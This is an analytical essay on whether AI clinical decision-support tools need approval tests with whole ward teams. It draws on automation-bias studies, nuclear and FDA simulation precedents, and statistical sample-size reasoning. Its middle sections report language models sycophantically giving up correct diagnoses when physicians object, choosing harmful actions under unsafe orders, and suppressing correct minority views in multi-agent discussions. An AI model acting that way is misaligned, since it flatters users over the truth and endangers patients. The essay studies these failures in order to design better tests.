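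Skitka's *Automation*, a report to the US space agency NASA, describes a companion experiment that shows how large the problem can be for individuals. Students performed simulated flight tasks, and some of the students had an automated aid. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments never were. These students still followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, or 65%.

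If two crew members erred at the same rate, formed their opinions separately, and always listened to whoever spotted the mistake, they would follow only about 43% of wrong instructions. Real crews did no better than individuals, so at least one of these conditions must not have held. The two people may have divided the tasks so that only one was watching each gauge, or each may have trusted the other to check. Flight simulation differs greatly from ward medicine, so clinical teams might do better or worse.

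In the crew study, training that focused on automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events that the automation hadn't reported. A short briefing like the one Festor and colleagues suggest might therefore help a doctor who sees an unsafe dose, but might do little for one who is waiting for a sepsis flag that never appears.

Groups can also improve decisions in ways unrelated to catching a machine's errors. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups and individuals who used AI to judge whether defendants would reoffend. The groups' decisions were fairer, meaning that their accuracy differed less between groups of defendants. The groups were also more willing than individuals to credit the AI for correct decisions. A clinical team that credits the software for its successes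 might check it less carefully next time, though that is a guess.

### Which situations the experiments cover

The table shows who pressed whom in each experiment. It also includes three situations that none of the experiments tested, so the cell for what changed is empty in those rows. One is the blood-thinner case, where a senior doctor supports unsafe advice and a junior doctor doubts it. This gap matters most for the argument, because some of the largest effects in the experiments without AI occurred when the pressure came from someone more senior. In another, a junior doctor tries to talk a senior one out of unsafe advice, which is how a team would be expected to protect the patient. In the third, a senior doctor dismisses sound advice, and the patient would lose the benefit of the software if the team deferred.

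| Who pressed whom | Was the advice wrong? | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse, played by a researcher, pressed a physician | Yes, deliberately | 2 of 38 physicians switched to accepting it | Festor and colleagues |
| A senior doctor presses a junior doctor to accept the advice | Yes | Empty | None |
| A junior doctor presses a senior doctor to reject the advice | Yes | Empty | None |
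| A senior doctor presses a junior doctor to reject the advice | No | Empty | None |
| No scripted pressure; anaesthetist and nurse | No | Nurses took a larger part; the call to the senior physician and some precautions came later | Wolf and colleagues |
| No scripted pressure; four intensive care staff | No planted errors | In better teams, doubts often followed a look at the ventilator | Bienefeld and colleagues |
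| No scripted pressure; students of equal rank | Sometimes, by accident | Possibly less discussion; all teams with the chatbot failed the same three tasks | Gustafsson and colleagues |
| Nobody; each clinician decided alone | In 3 of 12 recommendations | More correct decisions than without AI | Mastrianni and colleagues |
| No reported pressure; two-person crews outside medicine | Sometimes, deliberately | No fewer errors than people working alone | Skitka and colleagues |
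| Several AI models pressed one person outside medicine | About 30% of the time for each model | Agreement led to overreliance; one dissenting model reduced the pressure | Tsuchiya and Baba |

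## AI models that change their answer when clinicians disagree

In most of these experiments, the AI's advice stayed the same however much people argued about it. Older decision support works the same way. A sepsis flag, for example, stays on the screen whether or not the nurse believes it. But a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, may withdraw correct advice because a clinician objected. If a company tests such a tool only with clinicians who don't argue with it, the tool may behave differently when a ward team uses it. This is some of the best evidence for premise 3, that single-user results don't show how colleagues change what happens to the advice. It is weaker evidence for requiring a team test, because a company can measure much of the effect with scripted objections and no clinicians.

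### Why a model gives way

A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. If a doctor types that a dose is wrong, the objection becomes input for the next reply, alongside the patient's blood results. The model has no separate input for opinions, so its training determines how much the objection affects the reply.

Companies adjust their models using people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer answers that match what they already think. As a result, models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, attribute this to training models for consumer use, where an agreeable reply usually does less damage than it would in a hospital.

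Suppose the tool in the blood-thinner case is a language model that first recommends a safely low dose. The senior doctor types that this patient needs more, and the model changes its recommendation to a higher dose. The junior doctor can then no longer point to the screen to support the lower dose.

A clinician's influence on a model can also be harder to see. Lopez and colleagues gave 61 difficult published cases to eight models in 21 configurations. Each model analysed each case alone, then again after being given a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and told to do its own analysis. The share of runs in which the model's diagnoses matched at least three of the clinician's rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. When the clinician's list left out the right diagnosis, the models also left it out more often, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. A colleague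 who read the output later could easily think the clinician and the model had reached the same view independently.

### Three physicians against the model

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, tested how models respond when several clinicians object at once. They gave models 308 multiple-choice questions about common clinical cases. After the model answered, the next message said that one physician, three physicians or a hospital review committee disagreed. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, abandoned 1.4% of its correct answers when one physician named a particular wrong answer, 22.0% when three physicians did and 24.1% when the committee did. Adding a sentence saying that the current clinical guideline supported the model's original answer cut these figures to between 0% and 1.3%. GPT-4o did not look up the guideline, so the sentence alone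 had this effect.

Newer models weren't consistently firmer. For these models, Zhu and colleagues report only the results for messages that said the model was wrong without naming another answer. The table shows the share of correct answers each model gave up after such a message.

| Who disagreed | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | 0.0% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
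| Three physicians | 9.7% | 28.5% | 39.8% |
| Review committee | 29.6% | 13.2% | 21.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 initially answered 251 of the 308 questions correctly, or 81%. If three physicians had wrongly objected every time, it would have kept the right answer on about 151, or 49% of the 308. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* reports a milder result for five fairly recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, with 7.1% of responses sycophantic. Companies have since released newer models, which could be better or worse.

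The models were also more influenced by senior clinicians. In another experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the model received a clinician's answer together with the case. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 5.9% of the time if it came from a medical student and 16.7% if it came from a specialist in the field. The figures were 5.6% and 14.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, and 6.6% and 9.9% for Qwen3.7-plus. A correct answer from a medical student lowered Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy by 4.2 points compared with no opinion, while one from a specialist raised it by 8.8 points. A tool like this could strengthen the authority gradient by giving the least weight to the junior doctor who had just examined the patient.

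GPT-4o also followed physicians from a leading academic centre more often (6.6% of disagreements) than those from a rural hospital (2.8%). If a tool has information about where its users work, a team test at a famous teaching hospital may not predict how it will behave elsewhere.

Changing an answer when three physicians object may not be a mistake. Suppose each physician objects to 60% of a model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, which makes an objection three times as likely when the model is wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 got 57 questions wrong and 251 right, so the odds that an answer is wrong start at 0.23 to 1. One objection triples the odds to 0.68 to 1, a 41% chance of error, and the model should probably keep its answer. Three independent objections multiply the starting odds by 27, to 6.1 to 1, an 86% chance of error, and the model should change its answer.

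The physicians in the table were always wrong because the researchers used only questions that the model had answered correctly, and the model had no information about this selection. On a ward, though, two of the three physicians may have deferred to the third, and a model that treats their views as three independent opinions will change its answer too easily.

### How the objection is worded

The results also depend heavily on the script. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) put GPT-4o through three rounds of escalating pressure from a simulated Chief of Medicine, and it abandoned 96.2% of its correct diagnoses. When the user only asked it to check its answer, it abandoned 16.2%. In Zhu and colleagues' study, a senior physician repeated the same sentence for ten rounds, and GPT-4o changed a correct answer in 8.3% of cases. The two studies used different questions,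 but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A regulator could reach opposite conclusions about the same product depending on which script the company chose.

Supporting an objection with arguments or sources can make a model more or less likely to change its answer. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write plausible but false clinical arguments for wrong answers. When a clinician's message included one of these arguments, GPT-4o gave up 31.2% of its correct answers, compared with 1.2% when the clinician gave no argument. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials on five openly available models, in which invented citations had the opposite effect. After a model had answered, a challenge without any source overturned 8.7% of correct answers, while one that cited several fake sources overturned 5.7%. Perhaps an argument about the patient is more persuasive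 to a model than a journal reference.

Models also differ in how they respond to a clinician's reasons. In Lopez and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 switched to a plausible wrong diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% when the clinician gave none. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 42.9% and 73.9%. Giving reasons thus made GPT-5 more likely to abandon sound advice and Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely. Premise 3 depends on differences like this between products, and a test in which clinicians only read the model's first answer would miss them.

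The length of the conversation also matters. Ping and colleagues found that models gave in about 2.8 times as often when the user challenged an answer as when the first question already contained the false claim. One of their models, GPT-OSS-120B, gave in less than 1% of the time either way. *MedPRESS* (2026) tests models with simulated patients who state an unsafe belief and then push for four more turns. But in one of its conversations, GPT-OSS-120B gave safe answers for three turns and then agreed to something unsafe. One conversation can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a test with only one challenge can miss failures that appear later.

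### Orders to do something unsafe

*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models with unsafe requests instead of wrong diagnoses. The models chose a harmful option in 11.7% of 10.1 million outputs. Social pressure explains little of this, since the harmful share was 16.0% when a senior clinician gave a direct order and 14.3% with no added pressure. A short reminder to verify or escalate anything unsafe made much more difference, cutting these two figures to 9.6% and 8.3%.

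Even the cases without added pressure contained an unsafe request. In one example from Omar's *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, a 65-year-old man is due for a non-emergency procedure, and the request is to go ahead without formal consent "to keep the list on time". The comparison therefore measures the effect of a more forceful order, not the effect of asking at all. The harms also vary widely. In one case, the harmful choice is to leave out instructions about a daily laxative.

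The models in this study played a member of the hospital staff and picked one of four actions. Their role was closer to that of Hofling's nurses, who received an order, than to that of software advising a nurse. The study is a warning for companies that want AI to place orders or write discharge plans. It is weaker evidence on whether a tool would keep recommending the right dose during an argument.

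### Models that refuse justified corrections

A company could get a perfect score on every test of resistance by building a model that never changes its answer. Such a model would be dangerous whenever its first answer was wrong.

Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to keep its correct diagnoses under pressure, and the share it kept rose from 1.6% to 99.8%. But when given valid evidence against a wrong answer, the model corrected it only 59.7% of the time. Another training method reached 98.0% on this measure, but the model then kept only 11.2% of its correct diagnoses under pressure.

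The setting that controls how much GPT-5 reasons before it answers can have a similar effect without retraining. Lopez and colleagues found that the model accepted 86.4% of correct challenges with reasoning switched off and 26.3% with more reasoning, while its resistance to wrong challenges rose from 54.3% to 93.8%. But more reasoning doesn't always make a model firmer. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that reasoning models' own reasoning can lead them to accept an authority's wrong suggestion.

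A simple calculation shows why a test has to score both. Suppose the clinician is right in a share *s* of disputes with the model. If the model accepts a share *a* of correct challenges and resists a share *r* of wrong ones, its final answer is right in this share of disputes:

*sa* + (1−*s*)*r*

The next table applies the formula to Lopez and colleagues' figures. GPT-4o accepted every correct challenge but resisted only 3% of the wrong ones.

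| Share of disputes in which the clinician is right | GPT-4o | GPT-5, no reasoning | GPT-5, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.4% | 60.7% | 80.3% |
| 50% | 51.5% | 70.4% | 60.1% |
| 80% | 80.6% | 80.0% | 39.8% |

When GPT-4o and a clinician disagree, the model's final answer is right about as often as the clinician's, so it adds almost nothing. For GPT-5, the better reasoning setting depends on how often the clinicians using it are right. More and less reasoning work equally well when clinicians are right in about 40% of disputes, and less reasoning works better when they are right more often. A test that scored only resistance to wrong challenges would always favour more reasoning, even on wards where clinicians are usually right.

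A clinician working alone can ignore an AI that repeats its advice after they disagree, but in a team the repetition supports whoever accepted that advice. In the original blood-thinner case, the junior doctor might type in the kidney result. If the AI repeats the same unsafe dose, the senior doctor has one more reason not to return to the bedside, which raises *q* in the two-clinician model.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives its top mark only to a model that neither gives in nor becomes "unhelpfully rigid" when a user disagrees. But its scale describes only disputes in which the user is wrong, so a company using it would have to add cases in which the user is right.

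### Several models discussing a case

Developers have also built systems in which several models with assigned roles, such as radiologist and neurologist, discuss a case and give a joint answer. The models' agreement is often weak evidence that the answer is right, so these systems may not be a good low-cost substitute for a second clinician.

In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model answered medical exam questions separately, read a summary of all three analyses and answered again. They agreed more often the second time. On US licensing exam questions, unanimous final answers were right 81% to 94% of the time when the copies had agreed from the start, but only 58% to 63% of the time when they had begun with a two-to-one split. When the lone dissenter had the right answer, it switched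 to the majority's wrong one in 59% to 72% of cases. A clinician who saw only the final vote couldn't tell whether the copies had agreed from the start, so a product should show the initial votes.

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined 14,400 runs of six medical multi-agent systems. In 28.8% of cases the final answer relied on a role's authority instead of evidence, and in 5.1% the group suppressed a correct minority view. Another AI identified these failures. When the researchers checked its judgments against those of medical experts, it had wrongly flagged failures more often than it had missed them, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

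The instructions given to the model in charge can matter more than the choice of model. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, simulated a spine surgery department with seven roles and 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. They kept the medical evidence word for word the same and changed only the instructions to the chair and its deputy. The chair chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs with no assigned personality, 93% with an autocratic one and 2% with an avoidant one. Nearly all the decisions still planned surgery at some point, so the personalities mostly affected timing. The personality instructions also included rules such as deciding quickly, so part of the result is unsurprising. But instructions that described only character traits kept 57% of the autocratic effect and 76% of the avoidant one.

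Repeated runs also agreed with each other more often under these two personalities, but only about as often as chance predicts when nearly every decision is the same. A company could present that agreement as evidence of reliability when it had only written a bossier prompt.

### Invented physicians and real teams

Nearly all of the pressure in these studies came from text that researchers wrote or had a model write, not from real physicians. Real colleagues give reasons, change their minds and are often right. They also don't usually express disagreement with software through multiple-choice questions. The gap between 8.3% and 96.2% for the same model suggests that results from scripted tests should not be used to estimate what will happen on a ward.

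Lopez and colleagues also ran a test closer to practice, using diagnoses and plans that 28 real clinicians had written for six cases. With 67 of these submissions in its input, GPT-4o matched at least three of the clinician's diagnoses in 79.4% of runs, compared with 8.3% when it worked alone. So the model adopted real clinicians' views as well as invented ones. However, the clinicians weren't present to argue with the model, and the researchers didn't measure how its replies affected anyone's decision.

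A model can respond only to what somebody types or a microphone picks up. The senior doctor in the blood-thinner case might reject the dose aloud without anyone telling the model, leaving its advice unchanged on the screen. Or the junior doctor might type "my consultant disagrees", which tells the model that a senior doctor objects but not why. Scripted tests can measure how a model responds to each message, but only tests with real clinicians can show which messages teams send and whether anyone notices when the answer changes.

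A team test would also show how people react when the model changes its answer, which a scripted test of the model alone cannot show. If the model drops its correct advice after the senior doctor objects, the junior doctor may take this as proof that doubting the dose was foolish. Or the change may make everyone trust the tool less and check the dose themselves, which would protect the patient.

### What approval should fix when the model changes

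A team test covers one version of a tool, and a company can change how the tool handles disagreement without changing the screen. In the FDA's example of improved software for finding gut lesions, the company said the change didn't affect human factors because the screen stayed the same. That reasoning fails for a language model because its replies are a large part of what the user interacts with.

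The approved description should therefore specify the exact model version, the standing instructions, the amount of reasoning and what the tool knows about each user's rank and workplace. Most of these have changed results in the experiments above, sometimes by more than replacing the model would. In Bai and colleagues' simulation, changing the chair's personality shifted the share of immediate operations by tens of percentage points, while changing the model shifted it by 3 to 20.

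A company whose hospital product relies on another company's model may not control when that model changes. Ping and colleagues chose openly available models partly because suppliers can change other models without notice. The product's maker should have to show that it can keep the model version fixed, or at least that it will find out about a change before clinicians do.

A practical rule would have the company rerun a fixed set of scripted disputes after each change to the model, with the clinician right in some and wrong in others. The regulator and the company would agree in advance how far the score on each type of dispute could move before the company had to test with real teams again. This would be faster and cheaper than repeating a full team test after every update, and it would allow corrections and better models, which freezing the model would block. Scripts can also be repeated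 many times, which is useful because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Lopez and colleagues ran every case 20 times, which would be impractical with a ward team.

Nobody has shown that scripted scores predict what teams do. A company could start to find out by running the scripts and its first team test on the same version of the model, then repeating both after a major update.

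## Using team simulation as evidence for approval

A company that wants to test its tool with teams before approval will usually have to stage the situation, because it would be unethical to give ward staff a dangerous dose recommendation for a real patient to see what they did. Premise 4 is that a staged test can measure the effect of colleagues well enough, at an affordable cost. The evidence supports a weaker version of this. About 15 teams are enough to find ways a team can go wrong with a product, and most device companies could probably afford that. Measuring how often teams go wrong takes many more, and a staged test of any size can't establish whether staff would behave the same way on a real ward.

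### Clinical simulation and fidelity

In a clinical simulation, clinicians treat a stand-in for a patient, such as a manikin, an actor or a written case, under conditions that resemble their work. The clinicians are real, whereas "in silico" evaluation models both clinicians and patients on a computer. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Dorosan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in silico methods as a way to try out decision support before a clinical trial, such as by checking whether a hospital would have the resources to act on the software's predictions.

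In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) programmed "synthetic psychologists" to accept, change or postpone an AI's ratings of depression and trauma. They ran 480,000 simulations based on 276 interviews, which no one could do with people. But the researchers set how likely the synthetic psychologists were to accept a rating. A similar model of a ward could calculate the harm if nurses kept quiet about a third of their doubts, but it couldn't show whether nurses would keep quiet that often.

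Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the real situation in a given respect. Physical fidelity is about the room and equipment, and clinical fidelity is about whether the patient's illness is medically believable. Social fidelity, which matters most for a team test, is about whether the people in the room treat one another as colleagues of their rank would. A simulated ward with working monitors and a lifelike manikin can still have poor social fidelity, because a junior doctor can contradict an actor playing a senior doctor without having to work under that person afterwards.

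Realistic simulation is expensive, and a test doesn't need to be realistic in every respect. Lyell, Lustig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support* that a simulation only has to capture the essence of the clinician's task. They gave 34 medical students nine written cases with chest X-rays on an ordinary website. The students made the right diagnosis in 60% of cases without software, 81% when the software's advice was correct and 49% when it was incorrect. Because some cases had no software, the experiment could measure the harm of incorrect advice separately from the benefit of correct advice, which the trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan couldn't do.

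How realistic a test is can change the result, though. According to *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements*, nurses assessed patients' risk less accurately in a realistic physical simulation than on paper. A company free to choose paper cases might therefore get a better score for the same product.

### Criteria for judging a simulation

Regulators need a way to judge the quality of the simulation studies they receive. In *Clinical Simulation in the Regulation of Software as a Medical Device*, O'Driscoll, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tried to provide one through an eDelphi study. In this method, experts answer online questionnaires in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Of the 33 experts who completed the study, 12 were academics, 11 worked in industry, seven worked for regulators and three worked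 in policy.

The panel started with 55 possible criteria. A criterion was kept if more than 60% of the panel rated it important or very important and no more than 10% rated it unimportant. Forty-three met both thresholds, and the researchers named the resulting set SIROS, for "simulation for regulation of SaMD" (software as a medical device). The table gives one example from each of SIROS's seven domains.

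| Domain | Number of criteria | Example | Panel rating it important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and context | 4 | Describe the software and its intended users | 100% |
| Overall study design | 6 | Discuss possible biases | 100% |
| Study population | 4 | Recruit clinicians who match the intended users, for instance in staff level | 91% |
| Delivery of the simulation | 6 | Describe the role of any facilitator | 64% |
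| Fidelity | 11 | Use a clinical scenario that closely matches the intended use | 94% |
| Software and AI | 4 | Describe any algorithm that keeps learning | 100% |
| Study analysis | 8 | Describe the analysis, including whether the unit is an individual, team or group | 100% |

The fidelity criteria cover the concept of the simulation, the patient cases, the clinical scenario and the facilities, but not the other people on the team. Teams appear only in the last row of the table, as one possible unit of analysis. So a company could meet all 43 criteria by testing doctors one at a time, each alone in a perfect copy of a hospital ward.

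A reviewer who wants simulations to include colleagues could still use one criterion, which 73% of the panel rated important. Under this criterion, a company should explain and justify a lack of fidelity in any aspect of the simulation, so a reviewer could reasonably ask why a ward simulation has no nurse.

SIROS is best read as a sensible list of things to report, because the panel's agreement is weak evidence that simulation works. The experts rated how important each criterion was, not whether simulations that meet the criteria predict what happens in hospitals. The second round removed none of the 43 criteria that reached it. About half of the panel lived in the United Kingdom, and O'Driscoll and colleagues report that some members misunderstood terms in the early questions.

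### Where regulators have accepted simulation

The closest precedent for a team test comes from nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews integrated system validation. O'Hara (2021) defines this as performance-based testing of whether hardware, software and personnel together meet the requirements and support safe operation. The company therefore tests a control room crew as part of the system.

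NuScale, an American reactor company, designed a plant in which one control room runs up to 12 small reactors. NRC rules didn't cover such a plant, and there was no existing one to observe, so the company tested its staffing plan in a simulator. In August 2016, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, two crews each went through three demanding scenarios over two weeks, and the NRC audited one week. A later, broader validation used three crews and 12 scenarios, according to a presentation by NuScale (2020).

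The company then asked to cut the minimum crew from six licensed operators to three, and ran another test with two crews and three new scenarios. One scenario simulated damage to a reactor core, partly to put the operators under stress. The NRC accepted the smaller crew in May 2021. Its evaluation, which NuScale (2021) published, shows how closely a regulator can examine a test of this kind:

- NRC staff watched recordings of every run.
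- They checked that NuScale hadn't chosen operators for good performance. The company said it had gone by availability and location.
- They compared the 30 hours of simulator training with the test and found that only three of the 20 test events had come up in training.
- They asked why all three operators were in the room at the start of each scenario, when the plan allowed one of them to be elsewhere on the site. NuScale answered that two people could handle the urgent actions, and the NRC agreed.

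The last question has an obvious hospital equivalent, since the senior doctor is often somewhere else.

The crews completed every task except one administrative job with no time limit. But there were only six runs, with two crews and three scenarios, and six successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. The NRC could accept so few runs because the plant's safety hardly depends on its operators. The approval applies only if the safety analysis doesn't rely on operators to act in any accident the plant is designed to withstand. With a dosing tool, by contrast, a patient's safety may depend on whether someone rejects the dose.

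The NRC also judged the crews on completed tasks, workload and awareness of the plant's condition, none of which measures whether an operator would contradict a supervisor. The nuclear case is good evidence that a regulator can assess a whole crew in a simulator, but it isn't a precedent for testing how crew members respond to social pressure.

Medical regulators accept simulation too, although with one user at a time. The FDA's guidance *Medical Devices with Sharps Injury Prevention Features* (2005) recommends simulated use for needles with safety guards. Health professionals try the device on a substitute for a patient, which for some injections can be a piece of fruit. The guidance suggests testing 500 devices. If none fails, there is 97.5% confidence that the true failure rate is at most 0.7%. Innolitics (2022) summarises one clearance on this basis, for an insulin-injection device with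 a sliding needle guard. The applicant submitted laboratory tests and a simulated-use study of 500 samples, but no clinical study.

A ward team can't treat dozens of patients in a session the way a nurse can try dozens of needle guards, so the needle guidance is more useful for its rules on who takes part. Evaluators should have no conflicting financial interest in the device, though the company may pay them for their time. NuScale's operators wouldn't have comfortably met that standard, since the company had hired them. Using several sites also reduces bias.

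### Behaviour in simulations and at work

Participants in a simulation know that they are being watched and that no patient can die, so they may not behave as they would at work. Studies comparing simulations with real work have had mixed results.

Overall teamwork seems fairly similar in simulations and real emergencies. Couto, Kerrey and colleagues (2015), in *Teamwork Skills in Actual, In Situ, and In-Center Pediatric Emergencies*, scored 132 videos from an American children's hospital on a scale from 0 to 44. Average scores were 31.2 in real emergencies, 31.1 in simulations in the emergency department and 32.3 in a separate simulation centre. The researchers had expected lower scores in the centre, but teamwork there was similar even though only 10% of staff thought its simulations were realistic, compared with 59% for those in the department. So a company may not need to run its simulations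 on a real ward. However, an average teamwork score can stay the same even if staff challenge their seniors more often in one setting than in another.

Studies disagree on whether specialists reading images alone do better or worse in a test than in practice. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) reports that nine radiologists read mammograms more accurately, and differed less from one another, in the clinic than when they read the same images in an experiment. But when Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, had ten Australian specialists reread 200 mammograms each, the specialists tended to do better in the test. Their test readings agreed with their original reports almost as well as other specialists' first and second readings of a single set agreed with each other (0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). If even the direction of the error is uncertain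 for individuals, a regulator shouldn't apply a standard correction to a team's results.

Willingness to act may carry over from simulation to practice less well than skill does. In *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026) had emergency doctors decide online which injured patients to transfer to a specialist trauma centre. They then compared the decisions of 38 of these doctors with their hospital records.

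Among doctors who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year, those who were better at telling severe from minor injuries in the simulation also tended to be better at it in practice (a correlation of 0.46). There was no correlation among doctors who saw fewer such patients. Doctors' general readiness to transfer patients in the simulation did not match their readiness at work in either group. In the simulation, the doctors transferred 84% of severely injured patients and 37% of those with minor injuries. In practice, the typical doctor transferred two of the nine severely injured patients they saw each year, and 15 of the 579 with minor injuries.

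Half of the simulated injuries were severe, compared with fewer than 2% of real ones, which may explain much of the gap. The sample was also small, and each doctor worked alone. But the result is worrying for a team test, because social pressure probably affects people's readiness to act more than their ability to spot a problem. It is also a reason not to fill a test with bad advice, because teams will start to distrust all of a tool's recommendations if half of them are dangerous.

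On balance, a failed team test deserves more weight than a passed one. If teams give a dangerous dose while they know observers are watching, we have little reason to expect more care at the end of a night shift. Some participants might go along with the actor only because they know the patient is a manikin, so even a failure isn't conclusive. Interviews after the test could help identify these participants.

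### An illustrative test for a dosing tool

The following design is a hypothetical example for the dosing tool in the blood-thinner case. It includes one senior doctor who supports unsafe advice and another who dismisses sound advice. The existing team experiments included neither situation.

| Feature | Choice |
|---|---|
| In the room | A ward nurse and a junior doctor from the same hospital, with a confederate who plays the senior doctor |
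| Cases | Four patients in random order; the tool recommends a safe dose for three and a dangerously high one for a patient with failing kidneys |
| Pressure to accept unsafe advice | The senior doctor approves the high dose and turns to the next patient; if someone hesitates, the senior doctor repeats once that the dose is fine |
| Pressure to refuse safe advice | For one of the other patients, the senior doctor says the dose looks wrong and gives no reason |
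| Comparison | Other teams, chosen at random, treat the same patients with a senior doctor who offers no opinion |
| Outcomes | Whether the nurse starts the unsafe dose; whether the team refuses the safe dose that the senior doctor criticised |
| Pass mark | Among 29 teams under pressure, no unsafe doses and at most four refusals of the safe dose |

The infusion pump records the dose, so no observer has to decide whether a hint counted as a challenge. An observer should still note who said what, because the company will need to know why a team failed.

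The script has to include a point where the senior doctor gives way. In this design, that happens when someone says that the kidneys can't clear the drug, or asks outright for a lower dose. If the senior doctor never gave way, the only safe outcome would be open refusal, which is more than most wards require of a nurse. But because the senior doctor's response is scripted, the test can measure whether the nurse or the junior doctor speaks up, but not whether a real senior doctor would listen. In the two-clinician model, *q* depends on both.

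A company could instead use real senior doctors without briefing them. That would be more natural, but many of them would reject the dose at once, and their teams would then face no pressure. Using an actor ensures that every team faces the same problem.

The regulator, or a body it appoints, should write this script and use it for every product of the same kind. Small changes in a senior person's manner had large effects in the experiments on speaking up, so a company that wrote its own script could make the senior person gentle to get better results. A shared script is still artificial and can't represent all senior doctors, but it ensures that differences between products don't come from the wording.

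Companies could also pick teams that are likely to do well, for example from a hospital known for its open culture. Randomly assigning staff to teams would prevent much of this. *An observational study of self-monitoring in ad hoc health care teams* describes an emergency department where all medical staff must attend one of ten training days a year. On each day, the organisers randomly divided those attending into four teams, each with at least one physician and two nurses, and gave them an unexpected simulated cardiac arrest. A company could run its test on days like these at hospitals the regulator chose, provided staff could refuse to let it use their results. Staff would also have less chance to prepare if they didn't know which exercise was coming.

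### The number of teams

The FDA's usual minimum for a human factors test is 15 people per user group, so 15 teams is a natural place to start. If teams give the unsafe dose 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 15 teams does so is:

1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 79%

That is a reasonable chance of discovering the problem. The simulation is much weaker as proof of safety, because 15 teams without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 18%.

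To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, a company needs 29 teams with no failures, because 0.9²⁹ is 4.7% and 0.9²⁸ is 5.2%. The pass mark in the illustration comes from this calculation, and the limit of four refusals comes from a similar one. Four or fewer refusals among 29 teams would show that teams refuse the safe dose less than 30% of the time. The limit for refusals is looser because a refusal often only delays treatment, although a patient with an untreated clot can also die.

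Many good products would fail such a strict test. If teams give the unsafe dose only 2% of the time, there is a 56% chance that none of 29 teams will give it, so almost half of such products would fail. A company could instead test 61 teams and pass with up to two failures, which gives the same 95% confidence. A product with a 2% failure rate would then pass 88% of the time.

The 10% limit is debatable. The physicians in the London intensive care experiment let 17% of unsafe recommendations stand while deciding alone. If teams let the same share stand with a new tool, the tool would pass the 29-team test about once in 200 attempts. Regulators might then reject almost every tool, including some that are safer than having no tool, since a senior doctor can also choose a bad dose without software.

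A fairer test would compare teams that have the tool with teams that don't, with the senior doctor proposing the same dose in both groups. Suppose teams without the tool give the unsafe dose 15% of the time. A company might have to show with 95% confidence that the tool adds less than ten percentage points to that rate. If the tool adds nothing, the company needs about 158 teams in each group for an 80% chance of showing this. That is a lot of teams, but the comparison would separate the software's effect from the senior doctor's, which a test of pressure alone can't do.

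Measuring the effect of pressure also takes many runs. If pressure raises the rate of unsafe doses from 10% to 25%, a company needs about 100 independent runs with pressure and 100 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With 29 in each group, the chance is only about one in three.

It is tempting to reach 100 runs by giving each team several patients with unsafe advice. But a team with an assertive nurse will probably do well every time, so its runs tell the company less than the same number of runs by different teams. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the number of runs by:

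1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of runs per team, and *ρ* is how alike one team's runs are, from 0 (no more alike than runs by different teams) to 1 (always the same result). The table assumes that each team treats four patients with unsafe advice and that all of its runs belong to the same group.

| *ρ* | Multiplier | Runs needed per group | Teams needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 25 |
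| 0.2 | 1.6 | 160 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 250 | 63 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 400 | 100 |

Repeated runs can therefore greatly reduce the number of teams needed if *ρ* is low, but don't reduce it at all if *ρ* is 1. A company would have to estimate *ρ* in a pilot study. The formula also doesn't account for learning. A team that has caught one dangerous dose will check the next dose more carefully, so the illustrative design gives each team only one such dose.

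Regulators don't always require this correction. The FDA's needle guidance suggests that each evaluator try about an eighth of the devices (some 62 of 500), but its confidence tables treat all 500 trials as independent. Even a *ρ* of 0.02 would make them equivalent to only about 224 independent trials. Skipping the correction matters less for needle guards, which mostly fail for mechanical reasons, than for conversations.

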